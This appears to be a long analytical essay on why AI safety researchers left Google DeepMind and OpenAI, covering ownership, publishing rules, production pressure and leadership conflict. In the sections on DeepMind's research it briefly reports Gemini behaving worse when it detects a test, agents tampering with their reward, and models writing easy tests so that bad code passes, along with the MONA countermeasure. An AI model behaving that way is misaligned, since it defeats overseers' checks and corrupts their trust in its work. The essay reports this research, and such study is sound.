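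Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation on 14 September. He wrote that "AI has the potential to kill us all" (Asianet Newsable, *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits And Warns*). He said researchers had an extremely rudimentary understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want", and urged AI companies to end their "manic race". *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also wanted the companies to be more transparent and to coordinate on a pace that society could absorb. In his next job, he would help more people work effectively on reducing catastrophic risk.

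The date he left is uncertain. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote only that he had "recently resigned". Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026), a Russian news report, gives July, but no other source confirms it. If July is right, the attack on Hugging Face that month, which he cited as a warning, can hardly have been his main reason for leaving.

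Several newspapers connected both men with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned the week before and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Engels had been gone for about two weeks by then, so Coxon's example didn't cause him to leave, though it may have encouraged him to speak publicly.

Google has apparently not answered Engels or Chughtai by name. On 13 September, however, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis publicly agreed with much of what they were asking for. He endorsed an essay by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, which called on the industry to pace its work and let in independent evaluators. According to Asianet Newsable, Hassabis said the essay "points towards the right path forward", though its details still needed work. He had proposed an industry standards body in July.

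### Two departures that don't count

Robert O'Callahan announced on 25 September that he was leaving Google, and Financial Express reported it alongside the exits of Engels, Chughtai and Coxon. He shouldn't be counted among the safety staff, because he had worked mostly on debugging since joining Google Research in 2022 and had lately been improving tools for designing chips. He called the leading companies' pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible", but wrote that his exit, which he had planned around a backpacking trip, had "nothing to do with the recent spate of viral resignations".

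His reasons are still informative about working at Google. His team was trying to make AI cheaper and faster, which he didn't think was good for people, and he found it "practically impossible" to move to a project that wouldn't speed AI up.

René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android, was the only other person Turner knew of who had resigned over the Pentagon contract. He wasn't on DeepMind's safety team. By early October, only three members of the team had publicly announced resignations that year. Others may have left without announcing it, since researchers with no public complaint often just update a profile page.

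### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In late August Google began moving a much larger group, about 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which runs lobbying and public policy. Drecksler (2026) noted in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story after reviewing an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

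Despite that headline, the group was the responsibility team, not ASAT. It tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Its main concerns are therefore misuse and effects on users, while ASAT's researchers mostly study whether a model could pursue goals of its own and how its overseers would notice.

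Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is technical work to prevent severe harm, so a broad count of safety staff, such as Zico Kolter's total of 200 at OpenAI, might include some of the 90. The number of those 90 who do such testing is unconfirmed.

The tests matter because a bad result could stop a launch. Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model was reaching a critical level of capability and Google lacked suitable protections, "then we would not be launching". King said that Google runs these tests throughout development and that no model had reached that level. Testers who do this work need early access to models and enough independence to report unwelcome results.

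Staff told managers they feared the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. It had argued nearly the opposite in 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two moves may not have involved the same people, but the reason Google gave in 2024 is a good argument against the 2026 move.

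The transfer doesn't lower DeepMind's retention if only departures from Google count, because the 90 people still work there. It may lead to resignations later. Some of the 90 asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. In 2024, by contrast, Google let Alex Irpan move from robotics to safety when he wanted a change. It is unconfirmed whether anyone on the responsibility team has resigned since the transfer.

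### Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind's wider losses

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, though some newspapers still gave him that title in September. In Google's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of the laboratory to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

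Dean announced the same day that he was leaving Google after 27 years. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner was pleased that Dean had, in effect, honoured his pledge, but found no public evidence that Dean had left over the Pentagon contract.

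DeepMind had already lost other senior people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who co-invented AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, joined Anthropic.

Three current engineers and one former employee told Nolan about the mood inside the laboratory. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months, and staff were frustrated at being behind. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and some engineers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google had given some staff large retention bonuses. Its spokesperson said people regularly move between technology companies.

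The three safety researchers don't fit this pattern well. Engels turned down two of the companies whose shares others wanted and went to a nonprofit, while Turner became unemployed. Gemini engineers were unhappy that Google was falling behind its competitors, but Engels and Chughtai wanted the whole industry to slow down. Faster releases and better coding models might have kept some of the engineers at Google without addressing Engels's or Chughtai's concerns.

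The two groups have a few things in common. The offers to Engels show that the companies competing for DeepMind's engineers also wanted to hire its safety researchers. If he had accepted one, his departure would have looked much like that of any other researcher hired by a rival. Turner's complaint also resembles that of the engineers who told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence. Google had signed a contract that conflicted with a promise DeepMind made in 2018, and with the terms on which Hassabis said the founders had sold the company. But the August reorganisation came two months after Turner left, so it can't explain his decision. Engels left about two weeks after it and gave no sign that it had influenced him.

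### How long the leavers had served

Turner had been on the safety team for more than two years, according to Nolan. Chughtai entered the field in early 2022, so he had spent less than five years at DeepMind even if it was his first employer. Engels's start date is unconfirmed. By comparison, Jan Leike left DeepMind after four years, and Victoria Krakovna has been there for nearly 10. At least five of the eight gridworlds authors stayed much longer than Turner did.

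DeepMind's safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2024, so many of its members in 2026 had joined fairly recently. Most of those who left would have had short careers there even if new and old members were equally likely to go. The early recruits who remain had also already passed up many chances to leave. For these reasons, the resignations don't show that newer researchers are less attached to the company than the first ones were. A fair comparison would follow everyone who joined in, say, 2024 for four years, which is how long Leike stayed, and that period doesn't end until 2028.

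## Ownership: a Google subsidiary and a start-up controlled by a nonprofit

Alex Turner left DeepMind because of a contract that Google, its owner since 2014, had signed. DeepMind's leaders sought legal independence from Google but never won it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later took in investors, chiefly Microsoft. DeepMind's safety researchers therefore had a rich owner that could afford to leave them to their work, while OpenAI's saw a charity turn into a business. This difference could plausibly explain the two staffing histories, but the timing of most departures does not fit it.

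### How Google came to own DeepMind

Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and an early investor in DeepMind, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School website that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety. Tallinn added that he hadn't known the details of the negotiations, so his account is second-hand, though well informed.

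DeepMind kept its headquarters in London and a degree of independence, according to *Book Review*, an article about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis. Hassabis says the founders sold the company on terms that ruled out military use of their technology.

DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board. Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind scientist who later criticised the Pentagon contract, has written that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed.

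DeepMind's managers continued to negotiate with Google for a more independent structure. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, they proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, unlike the neutral board that Tallinn had described. Hassabis later said that he had redirected his energy from negotiating safeguards to building trust.

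In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain as part of its response to ChatGPT. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby around then that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". The merger ended DeepMind's campaign for independence and put it in charge of the models Google needed for its products.

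### How OpenAI took on investors

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in an email that somebody other than Google should develop powerful AI first, and suggested that the technology could belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the email to argue against OpenAI's later restructuring. OpenAI became a nonprofit in 2015, and in its filings for 2016 and 2017 it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026).

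In its 2018 Charter, a page of principles, OpenAI described its "primary fiduciary duty" (a duty to put someone else's interests first) as a duty to humanity. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

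But the Charter also says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI, because arguing for safety would not be enough, and it does not commit OpenAI to moving slowly. Employees could quote it as easily in favor of building larger models quickly as in favor of waiting.

OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and talented people. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

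Irpan (2020) noted in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that OpenAI's safety team was on the for-profit side, along with the language and robotics teams. OpenAI said its daily work would not change and that it was focusing on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return.

Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019, and its total passed $13 billion in the following years, according to The Decoder. After the board crisis of November 2023, investors reportedly began to demand that OpenAI give up its nonprofit status. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it failed to convert by the end of 2025. An earlier investment of $6.6 billion carried a similar condition, with a deadline of October 2026.

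OpenAI first planned a complete split between the business and the nonprofit. In May 2025 it announced instead that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the change on 28 October after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the result:

| Shareholder | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% |
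| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation's share was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. The Foundation can control the company with a quarter of the shares because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, initially also sat on the company's board, so the company's directors were largely overseeing themselves. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares, and their profits are no longer capped.

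OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". A critic quoted by Fortune objected that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which would make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Microsoft has a great deal of influence over OpenAI but, unlike Google with DeepMind, it doesn't own the laboratory outright and can't simply merge it with one of its own.

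### Why ownership might affect safety staff

One argument that ownership affected retention is partly about money. Google already had a very profitable business and could pay for years of safety research that nobody could sell, such as Victoria Krakovna's work on side effects and Tom Everitt's causal diagrams. OpenAI had to keep persuading investors, and successful products were the best way to do so. A company in that position will be tempted to give scarce chips to the team working on its next product before the team preparing for superintelligence, which is roughly what the Superalignment team complained about.

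In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a legal brief supporting Elon Musk's challenge to the company's restructuring. They argued that nonprofit control had been central to recruiting people, who were told that they would be building AI for humanity rather than for shareholders. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law, told Obsolete that emails released in Musk's lawsuit also showed that OpenAI had chosen a nonprofit structure because it helped with recruiting. If so, OpenAI had hired people who cared about its legal form and had given them written promises to check it against. Such people have more reason than most to leave if they think their employer has broken its word.

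Todor Markov, one of the AGI safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, fits this description. In a declaration filed with the brief, he said he left after losing trust in the leadership. He had concluded that the Charter was a "smokescreen" that attracted and kept idealistic people but did nothing to restrain OpenAI's growth. He wrote this after leaving, in support of a lawsuit against the company, and his view may have hardened in the meantime. It is still direct testimony from a safety researcher that the gap between the Charter and the company's conduct contributed to his exit.

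DeepMind's researchers had fewer promises to hold their employer to than OpenAI's did. DeepMind's founders had negotiated their terms with Google in private, and Google already owned the company when the safety team started in 2016, so anyone who joined the team knew who the owner was. Google made one public promise, not to build AI for weapons, and Turner probably left because Google broke it.

### Departures after each change

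If ownership by itself had a large effect on retention, safety staff would likely have left soon after it changed, or after DeepMind lost its chance of independence.

| Event | Date | Safety staff known to have left in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI creates its capped-profit company | March 2019 | Possibly Geoffrey Irving, who went to DeepMind in 2019 |
| Google ends talks on DeepMind's independence | April 2021 | None with a confirmed date |
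| Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | April 2023 | None with a confirmed date |
| OpenAI completes its recapitalisation | October 2025 | David Robinson; three researchers whom OpenAI fired |
| Google signs the Pentagon contract | April 2026 | Alex Turner, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai so far |

Irving's reasons for leaving OpenAI are unconfirmed. He brought with him a memo in favour of larger language models, so he was evidently not trying to get away from the expensive research that OpenAI wanted investors to fund.

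DeepMind's safety staff did not visibly leave in large numbers in either 2021 or 2023. Jan Leike left around the start of 2021, some months before Alphabet ended the talks over DeepMind's independence. He joined OpenAI, which had already taken investment from Microsoft, just after Dario Amodei's group had left. His reasons are unconfirmed, but OpenAI's ownership did not deter him.

DeepMind's safety team kept growing after the merger. The departure dates of Irving, Pedro Ortega, Richard Ngo and Jonathan Uesato are unconfirmed, so two or three of them could have left within a year of one of these events. But none of the four is known to have blamed Google's ownership, and a large walkout would have been hard to hide.

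It is easy to understand why few researchers left DeepMind in 2021. When the talks ended, their managers lost a hope of independence, but the researchers still worked for a Google subsidiary and their jobs had not changed. OpenAI's restructuring in 2019, by contrast, altered the terms on which people had already joined. The merger is harder to explain in terms of ownership, since it moved DeepMind much closer to Google's products, but the safety team kept Shane Legg as its senior sponsor and Google went on paying for more researchers.

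OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025 made the company look more like an ordinary business than any earlier change had, but none of the four people in the table is known to have given it as a reason for leaving. This is limited evidence that the recapitalisation did not lead people to leave, because many of those who cared most about nonprofit control had probably left by then. The final terms also kept the nonprofit in charge, as the former employees had asked.

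The Pentagon contract is the only event in the table that a safety researcher publicly named as his reason for leaving. Because Google owns DeepMind, DeepMind's models were available to a company that sells cloud services to governments, and DeepMind's leaders failed to stop the deal. An independent DeepMind might have refused it, or might have signed as OpenAI did. Engels and Chughtai gave reasons that would apply to any leading AI company.

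### Why Amodei's group took so long to leave

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019, more than 21 months before it announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. Someone who objected to the new structure in principle could have resigned in spring 2019, but Amodei stayed and agreed that November to become vice-president of research. He also used the new money to train GPT-3.

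His quarrel with OpenAI's other leaders also began before OpenAI had investors. In 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, he considered resigning over the idea of selling AGI to rival governments. The capped-profit company can't have caused that dispute, but the need for money did, because Greg Brockman had been looking for ways to raise funds.

The delay fits a slower effect better. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company, quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. The order of events supports their account. OpenAI needed billions for computing, so it created a company that could take investment. Microsoft's money paid for GPT-3, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling access to the model, little more than a year after saying that it was not working on commercial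 products. Amodei's group left about half a year after the sales began. OpenAI (2025) later wrote that Microsoft's stake had begun "as an investment in a research organization" and grown into one of the industry's most successful partnerships.

On this account, the new legal form mattered because of what it allowed OpenAI to do next. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and Amodei has instead stressed vision and trust. Business Today (2026) quotes him asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". The disagreement about vision could well have included the turn towards products. But distrust of Altman had other causes, including the conflicting promises about who was in charge, and could have arisen under any owner.

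### What the leavers chose instead

The people who left with Amodei founded another start-up rather than seek a rich parent company or a nonprofit. The start-up announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million. Amodei's plan for an ideal company was one-quarter "market". He had left Google Brain for OpenAI in 2016, so Google's wealth had not been enough to keep him.

Anthropic has since come under the same kind of pressure as OpenAI. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that the company's safety work made that pressure harder to cope with. Leike and John Schulman chose Anthropic in 2024 even though it also had investors and products, which suggests that these alone are not enough to drive safety researchers away. Paul Christiano's departure to start a nonprofit fits the ownership argument better, but his wish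 to work on theory may explain that choice just as well.

### How much ownership explains by itself

Google's wealth probably helped DeepMind most between 2016 and 2022, when its safety team could spend a long time on small simulated worlds and mathematical proofs without needing to bring in revenue. This may well have kept people who would have disliked working on products. The advantage shrank after the merger, when DeepMind became responsible for Gemini. Google could still pay for a larger team, but its safety researchers now worked in a laboratory with release deadlines.

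OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft when its managers turned down Superalignment's requests for chips. Investors gave the managers a reason to favour products, but the managers decided how much compute the team would get. Ownership therefore affected the researchers mostly through the freedom and resources their managers allowed them, and different managers with the same investors could have allowed more.

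The written promises affected retention through staff's trust in the company's leaders. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise to stop competing with a safer project, Index.vn reported, although the old Charter remained on its website. No safety researcher is known to have resigned over the omission. Markov objected to leaders who, in his view, had never meant to let the Charter restrain them. A change of owner would have resolved his objection only if the leaders had changed too.

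Imagining the two companies with different owners gives a rough idea of how much ownership alone affected retention. If Google had owned OpenAI in 2020, Amodei would have had less reason to worry about selling GPT-3 early, but he would still have distrusted Altman and refused to work with Brockman. If DeepMind had won its independence in 2021, it might have turned down the Pentagon and kept Turner for a few more months. But it would also have had to pay for its own chips as the cost of training leading models rose, and its safety team would then have faced much the same pressure as OpenAI's.

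## Research freedom and distance from products

Google's money could keep safety researchers at DeepMind only if managers let them spend it on work that no product needed, and for several years managers did. Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt could work on long-term problems and publish what they found, which may be why they stayed. At OpenAI, alignment researchers were already working with the company's large language models in 2020. Since 2023, however, DeepMind has moved its safety team much closer to its products and made publishing harder. If this freedom kept people at DeepMind, some of those who left after the change would probably have named its loss as a reason.

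### Everitt's causal incentives group

The best example of this freedom is the working group on causal models that Everitt founded with Ryan Carey in 2020. Its other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. FHI listed four papers that major AI conferences and journals had accepted by 2021. One was *Agent Incentives*, another was about how learning agents respond when a person overrides their actions, and a third extended causal diagrams to situations with several agents. Krakovna co-wrote the fourth, on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task.

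None of this was likely to help Google sell anything in 2021. Everitt could also choose collaborators from outside the company. Academics build their careers on published papers, so the group could hardly have worked if DeepMind had kept its results secret.

The research has continued while the rest of the safety team changed direction. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar still listed "causal alignment" among the team's areas of work. The researchers had proved that an observer can recover a capable agent's model of its world from its behaviour, without assuming that the agent is very rational. They were also developing ways to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. DeepMind was still funding the work nearly six years after the group began, although the researchers had yet to turn these measures into the practical tools they hoped for.

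Everitt's group was only a partial exception. Shah and Farquhar write that the team's alignment research had historically avoided current priorities for Gemini, because such projects took a lot of effort and addressed problems that seemed too unlike the risks the team expected from future systems.

### How OpenAI's alignment method became a product

Learning from human feedback began as alignment research and ended up in a product that millions of people use. After the backflip experiment, OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language models, with people comparing a model's answers instead of video clips. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

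Some people understandably regard this as a success. Alignment researchers had hoped AI systems would learn what people want rather than pursue a badly written goal, and now they had a method that worked outside the laboratory. Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, told 80,000 Hours that instruction following "really does generalise beautifully to everything". Daily use also tests the method in far more situations than researchers could invent, which exposes faults that the company has a commercial reason to fix.

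Others thought it diverted researchers towards work that OpenAI would have paid for anyway, as Oliver Habryka had argued about InstructGPT. By making language models more useful, alignment researchers may also have helped to speed up AI development. The method still depends on people being able to judge the answers. Shah became worried about misalignment because of arguments about superhuman systems, so he doesn't think success with current models is much evidence of how researchers will cope with those systems.

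The two views are compatible. The method made progress on the problem of specifying goals, but left open the problem that OpenAI later created Superalignment to solve. People who had joined to work on that harder problem risked losing chips and managers' attention to research that improved products. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power fits this description. John Schulman's wish to concentrate on alignment fits it less well, because he said that OpenAI had supported such work.

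Some safety researchers stayed even though their work was close to products. Most of the Reflection team remained at OpenAI after the split, although their work on summarising text was a direct forerunner of InstructGPT. But Paul Christiano left to do more theoretical work.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists value this sort of freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to biologists finishing their postdocs to see whether employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own research paid less.

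The answer isn't obvious, because two effects pull in opposite directions. If scientists enjoy open research, they will accept lower pay to do it. But open research may also give a company earlier access to useful discoveries, and the company may share the extra profit with its scientists. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a lecture at MIT, writes the resulting wage as:

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

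Here S is 1 if the employer allows open research and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the scientist's ability. The work is worth β₀ without open research, and open research adds βₛ. The scientist receives a share φ of that added value, and αₛ measures how much the scientist likes open research. An employer that allows open research pays less whenever the scientist's liking for it, αₛ, is larger than the scientist's share of the added value, φβₛ.

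Differences in ability make this hard to test. The best scientists can get high pay anywhere and tend to work for open employers, so a simple comparison makes it look as if openness raises pay. Stern's data showed this misleading pattern, so he compared different offers made to the same person, which holds ability constant. His main sample had 164 offers to 66 biologists. He asked whether each employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral research.

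The more open jobs paid the same person less, even when Stern excluded academic posts. An earlier version of the study, a 1999 working paper, put the difference at about 25 per cent, but the abstract of the published version gives no percentage.

The comparison is fair only if the employers were equally serious about each offer and the offers that allowed publishing did not differ in other ways that affect pay. The sample was also small and covered biologists choosing a job, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers stay longer in jobs that let them publish. Still, people would probably miss a freedom they were willing to accept lower pay for.

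Scientists also differ greatly in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give it up for no extra pay. More able scientists wanted more, as did those who published to advance knowledge rather than mainly to help them find jobs. Many safety researchers probably publish to advance knowledge, because a safety method kept secret inside one company can't make another company's models safer. A publication ban might therefore bother them more than most engineers.

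Another model in Williams's lecture, by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, helps explain why an employer might offer this freedom and later withdraw it. A firm that tells scientists what to work on has to pay them extra for the times they would have chosen something else. If a researcher would want $100,000 more to spend a year on a project they wouldn't have chosen, and the employer would pick such a project half the time, the firm has to pay about $50,000 more on average. That is worth paying when a valuable product is close, but not when it is many steps away and may never arrive. The economists were comparing universities with companies, but their reasoning applies reasonably well to DeepMind, which had little commercial use for safety research in 2017 and needed safeguards for Gemini by 2026.

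### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers today, in which Google researchers described the network design that OpenAI later used to build GPT.

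Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such a policy could affect safety researchers more than most, because they spend much of their time looking for weaknesses in models. Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the *Financial Times* report, reports DeepMind's response that the rules save wasted effort by telling researchers early on what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

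ASAT has continued to publish some unflattering results. Shah and Farquhar list a paper showing that Gemini may behave worse when it detects a test, in this case because it treated the test as one of strategy rather than alignment. The team also announced mostly negative results from its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts people can understand. But it has not published most of its work on safeguards, or its recent experiments in which AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. Some of this work may be unfinished. Nobody outside Google knows how many safety papers the company has blocked, if any.

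The best-known complaint about publishing at OpenAI came from Miles Brundage, who led policy research rather than technical safety work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people now scrutinised the company's publications that he found it hard to write about all the topics he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do there, and couldn't say which of his reasons for leaving mattered most.

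Brundage thought that leaving a company was more likely to benefit policy research than safety and security work. This makes sense, because people proposing rules for an industry are more credible when it doesn't pay them, and people studying a new model need access to it. A researcher who left later also accused OpenAI of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED report that the company had become more cautious about publishing on AI's economic downsides. Both complaints came from outside technical safety, so they are weak evidence about why alignment researchers left.

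### ASAT's turn to production

Shah and Farquhar say they now "focus more on landing things in production", for several reasons. Current models may be similar enough to the first systems that greatly speed up AI research that the same methods will work on both. Choices that companies make now may also affect how later models behave. And if progress is very fast, the next few Gemini models could themselves do AI research, and someone would have to align those models.

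The team's interpretability researchers, for example, moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders and helped Google build probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Others study how the later stages of training affect Gemini's behaviour, then work with the Gemini teams to put improvements into the product.

Shah described this work in an interview recorded in December 2025, stressing that the opinions were his own. Google has to produce a single model that follows instructions, runs fast, speaks many languages and meets perhaps 100 other requirements. Making the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at an unrelated task, so a researcher who adds useful safety examples to the training data may have to take them out again. Shah said the company does care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time. He advised outsiders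 to treat it as "apathetic" and show that their proposal won't damage anything else. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem.

ASAT has no veto over a launch. If Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to head safety and now co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule her. Shah doesn't think his team needs a veto, because he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He also admitted that launch schedules put pressure on safety tests. His team can ask for more time, but only a limited amount.

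These limits affect safety researchers' daily work. Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed people who "want to do the obvious thing and land it", rather than find the ideal method and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering and less machine-learning research than two years earlier. Someone who joined for the freedom Everitt had in 2020 might well find this work less attractive.

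The team still does some research without an immediate use, such as MONA, a method for dealing with models that cheat over several steps. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. It could write very easy tests and then bad code that passes them. Ordinary training rewards the whole sequence, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests by how useful they look for the rest of the job, and the later success of the code doesn't affect that score. The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating. The disadvantage is that the overseer may also reject a brilliant step that it doesn't understand. Shah thought companies might use the method as they train models on longer tasks. If they do, MONA will have moved from safety research into products, as learning from human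 feedback did.

### What the departures say about freedom

Some senior researchers left DeepMind at the time when it offered the most freedom. Leike gave up his own team there to join OpenAI, which was already selling access to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, argued there for more work on large language models. Evidently neither was looking for distance from products. Researchers who want to test ideas on the most capable models have to work near the people who build them, so those who are free to choose their problems may move closer to products.

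The timing of the 2026 resignations fits the argument better, since the three people known to have resigned left after Google had tightened its publication rules and while ASAT was doing more production work. But none of them is known to have named lost research freedom as a reason. Alex Turner objected to the Pentagon contract, Josh Engels had liked working at DeepMind, and Bilal Chughtai's call for more openness was about the industry rather than his own papers.

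Turner and Engels may have had reasons for leaving that they didn't give. Both went on to do research at a distance from any company's products, and they may have valued that. But Turner published a long, detailed account of what he thought Google had done wrong, and he would have had little reason to leave out a blocked paper or an unwelcome change of project.

Other DeepMind scientists lost more of their freedom to choose what they worked on. Google had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the AlphaFold papers within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing a July 2026 *Financial Times* report. The three AlphaFold researchers who went to Anthropic can't simply have been looking for a laboratory without products, since Anthropic also sells AI models. A Google spokesperson told Fortune in August that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy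 under Koray Kavukcuoglu. That promise concerns DeepMind's independence from the rest of Google, so DeepMind's own managers could still move researchers onto Gemini.

Everitt and Krakovna stayed through these changes, Everitt working on his theoretical programme and Krakovna on tests of advanced models. The shift to production may affect the team more through hiring than through resignations. If ASAT recruits mainly people who like putting safeguards into products, few newer members will miss the freedom of 2020, and researchers who want that freedom will look for jobs elsewhere and won't be counted in DeepMind's departure figures.

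## Conflict with leadership and departures in groups

Several people who left OpenAI said they no longer trusted its leaders. Such distrust can lead researchers to leave in groups. When a senior leader falls out with the chief executive and resigns, the researchers below lose the person who argued for their budget and perhaps their main reason for staying. Several can follow if that leader starts or joins a company that wants to hire them. This pattern fits the Anthropic split fairly well, but OpenAI's losses in 2024 only partly. DeepMind has also had serious conflicts, but none that led its safety researchers to leave as a group.

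### Complaining and leaving

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can react when an organisation gets worse. They can quit, which he called "exit", or stay and press for change, which he called "voice". According to a review in the *Economic Journal*, Hirschman showed that loyalty delays exit, and that it makes voice more effective because the loyal member could still leave.

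The best-known people to leave OpenAI tried to change the company from within before leaving. Dario Amodei considered resigning in 2017 but spent three more years bargaining over who would run the company. Jan Leike complained about his team's shortage of chips before he resigned. At DeepMind, Alex Turner wrote a counter-proposal to the Pentagon contract and resigned only after Google had signed the contract.

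If a vice-president complains and can't change the chief executive's mind, junior researchers who see this have little reason to expect better luck. If the vice-president then resigns, the remaining staff lose the colleague most likely to be heard, so complaining becomes less useful to them.

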